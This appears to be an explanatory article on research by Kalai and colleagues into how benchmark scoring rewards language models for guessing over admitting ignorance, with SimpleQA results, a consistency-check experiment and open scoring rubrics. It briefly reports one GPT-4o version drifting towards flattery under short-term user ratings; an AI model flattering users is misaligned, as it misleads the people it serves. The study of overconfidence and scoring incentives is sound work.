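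Kalai and colleagues examined four leaderboards in June 2025 to see how common this scoring is. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard are collections of existing tests, SWE-bench tests programming, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of very difficult academic questions. Nine of the ten distinct benchmarks on these leaderboards gave essentially no credit for "I don't know".

The exception was WildBench, in which language models grade answers to real users' requests out of 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a response that does not meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair response that may contain factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

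The survey covers only the most visible tests. HELM, for example, contains hundreds of evaluations, some of which treat an admission of ignorance as the correct answer. Kalai and colleagues note that much smaller leaderboards summarise such large collections because budgets and attention are limited.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how many errors a model makes. On SimpleQA, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made far more errors. Kalai and colleagues then told both models to make their best guess, because only right answers would earn credit.

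| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, ordinary question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When both models guessed, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so its lower score on the ordinary questions came from abstaining, not from knowing less. Its abstentions were also well chosen, since guessing instead added about 6 right answers and about 56 wrong ones per hundred questions.

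This result also limits the selection argument. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on this test, so developers do not choose models by accuracy alone. The argument is more persuasive if the pressure to choose by accuracy is described as steady but resistible.

### Telling the model how it will be scored

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks use open rubrics, which give the model the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. The penalty for a wrong answer determines how confident the model must be for answering to be worthwhile, as with the rewards for abstention described earlier. But here the model can read the rule and adjust to it, so the same benchmark can favor guesses in one run and caution in another.

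They tested the idea in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all the SimpleQA questions. They compared each model's ordinary answers with a simple consistency check:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model judges whether the two answers agree.
3. If they agree, the system returns the first answer. If they do not, it returns "I don't know".

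The table shows each model's average score before and after adding the check. With no penalty, the score is accuracy. With a penalty of 1, it is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

| Model | No rubric, penalty 0 | No rubric, penalty 1 | Open rubric, penalty 0 | Open rubric, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
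| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, so a developer who looks only at accuracy has a reason to reject it. But subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of wrong answers, which fell from about 28% to 9% for Gemini and from about 44% to 14% for GPT-5. Gemini gave 10 fewer right answers per hundred questions, and GPT-5 gave only 7 fewer.

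The open rubric also changed how the models behaved without the check. At a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok's from 0.02 to 0.22. When the instructions asked for a best guess, Claude's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46, because it had been abstaining on about a third of the questions. It then appeared to trail GPT-5 in knowledge by 4 points instead of 12.

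However, the models did not adjust enough and were still too confident when the instructions specified a penalty for errors. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

The table makes the case for open rubrics look clearer than it is, for two reasons. At a penalty of 1, the check improved Gemini's score by 0.09 whether or not the model could see the rubric, so the penalty was enough to make the check worthwhile without being stated. At a penalty of 0, the open-rubric test used a different procedure. The instructions asked for a guess, so when the two answers disagreed, the system picked the better one instead of abstaining. The small gains in that column therefore come from choosing between answers and do not show that the abstaining version of the check improves accuracy.

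Open rubrics allow a fair test of a system that can be cautious or not, as instructed. A model no longer loses accuracy points for being cautious by default, because the instructions specify when caution is not wanted. A developer could adopt the consistency check for ordinary use without lowering the model's score on that kind of benchmark.

### Would changing the benchmarks be enough?

Users may prefer confident answers. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions, and users who often get no answer might switch to a rival that always gives one. If so, developers would have a commercial reason to favour guessing, regardless of what benchmarks reward. Kalai and colleagues reply that the right balance depends on the use. An invented meaning for an acronym usually does little harm, while an invented capacity limit for a lift could injure people. A model that can follow different confidence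 thresholds could serve both uses. But users or developers would have to ask for caution where it is needed, and short-term user ratings have already pushed one version of GPT-4o towards flattery.

The consistency check also takes more computation, because it needs two answers and a comparison instead of one answer. The full experiment cost $2,778.56, partly because the models reasoned at length. Checking every answer could be expensive for a company that answers millions of questions. The company could reserve the check for certain questions, such as medical or legal ones, or train the model to abstain without it, as TruthRL does. Kalai and colleagues chose the check because it is simple, and they note that other methods are cheaper or more effective.

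People who ask a model a real question, such as one about a drug dose, don't state a penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary benchmarks are more realistic in this respect. They suggest that tests could apply penalties suited to each question without stating them, which would measure whether a model can judge how serious an error would be. Such tests would be closer to what users need, but someone would have to decide how bad each error is. A developer could also state a default threshold in the model's standing instructions, though the results at penalties of 3 and 9 suggest that current models would not reliably follow a strict one.

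The experiment shows that a different scoring rule would favour a different system, but it does not test whether developers would respond by building one. Some developers have started to report penalised scores. Kalai and colleagues took the rule with a penalty of 1 from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, where it appears as a "net score". Artificial Analysis publishes its own net score, and its version of a legal benchmark now gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination. Net scores on AA-Omniscience have risen since it appeared, but models also became more capable over the same period, so the benchmark may not have caused the rise.

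Three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in who is held responsible for hallucinations. They place much of the responsibility on public benchmarks, but a developer can score its own candidate models by any rule it likes. OpenAI's published guidelines already rate giving no answer as better than giving a wrong one, so the company could apply that ranking internally before the leaderboards change. Public scores still matter because customers and investors compare them, and a company that accepts a lower accuracy score to avoid errors may appear to have fallen behind.
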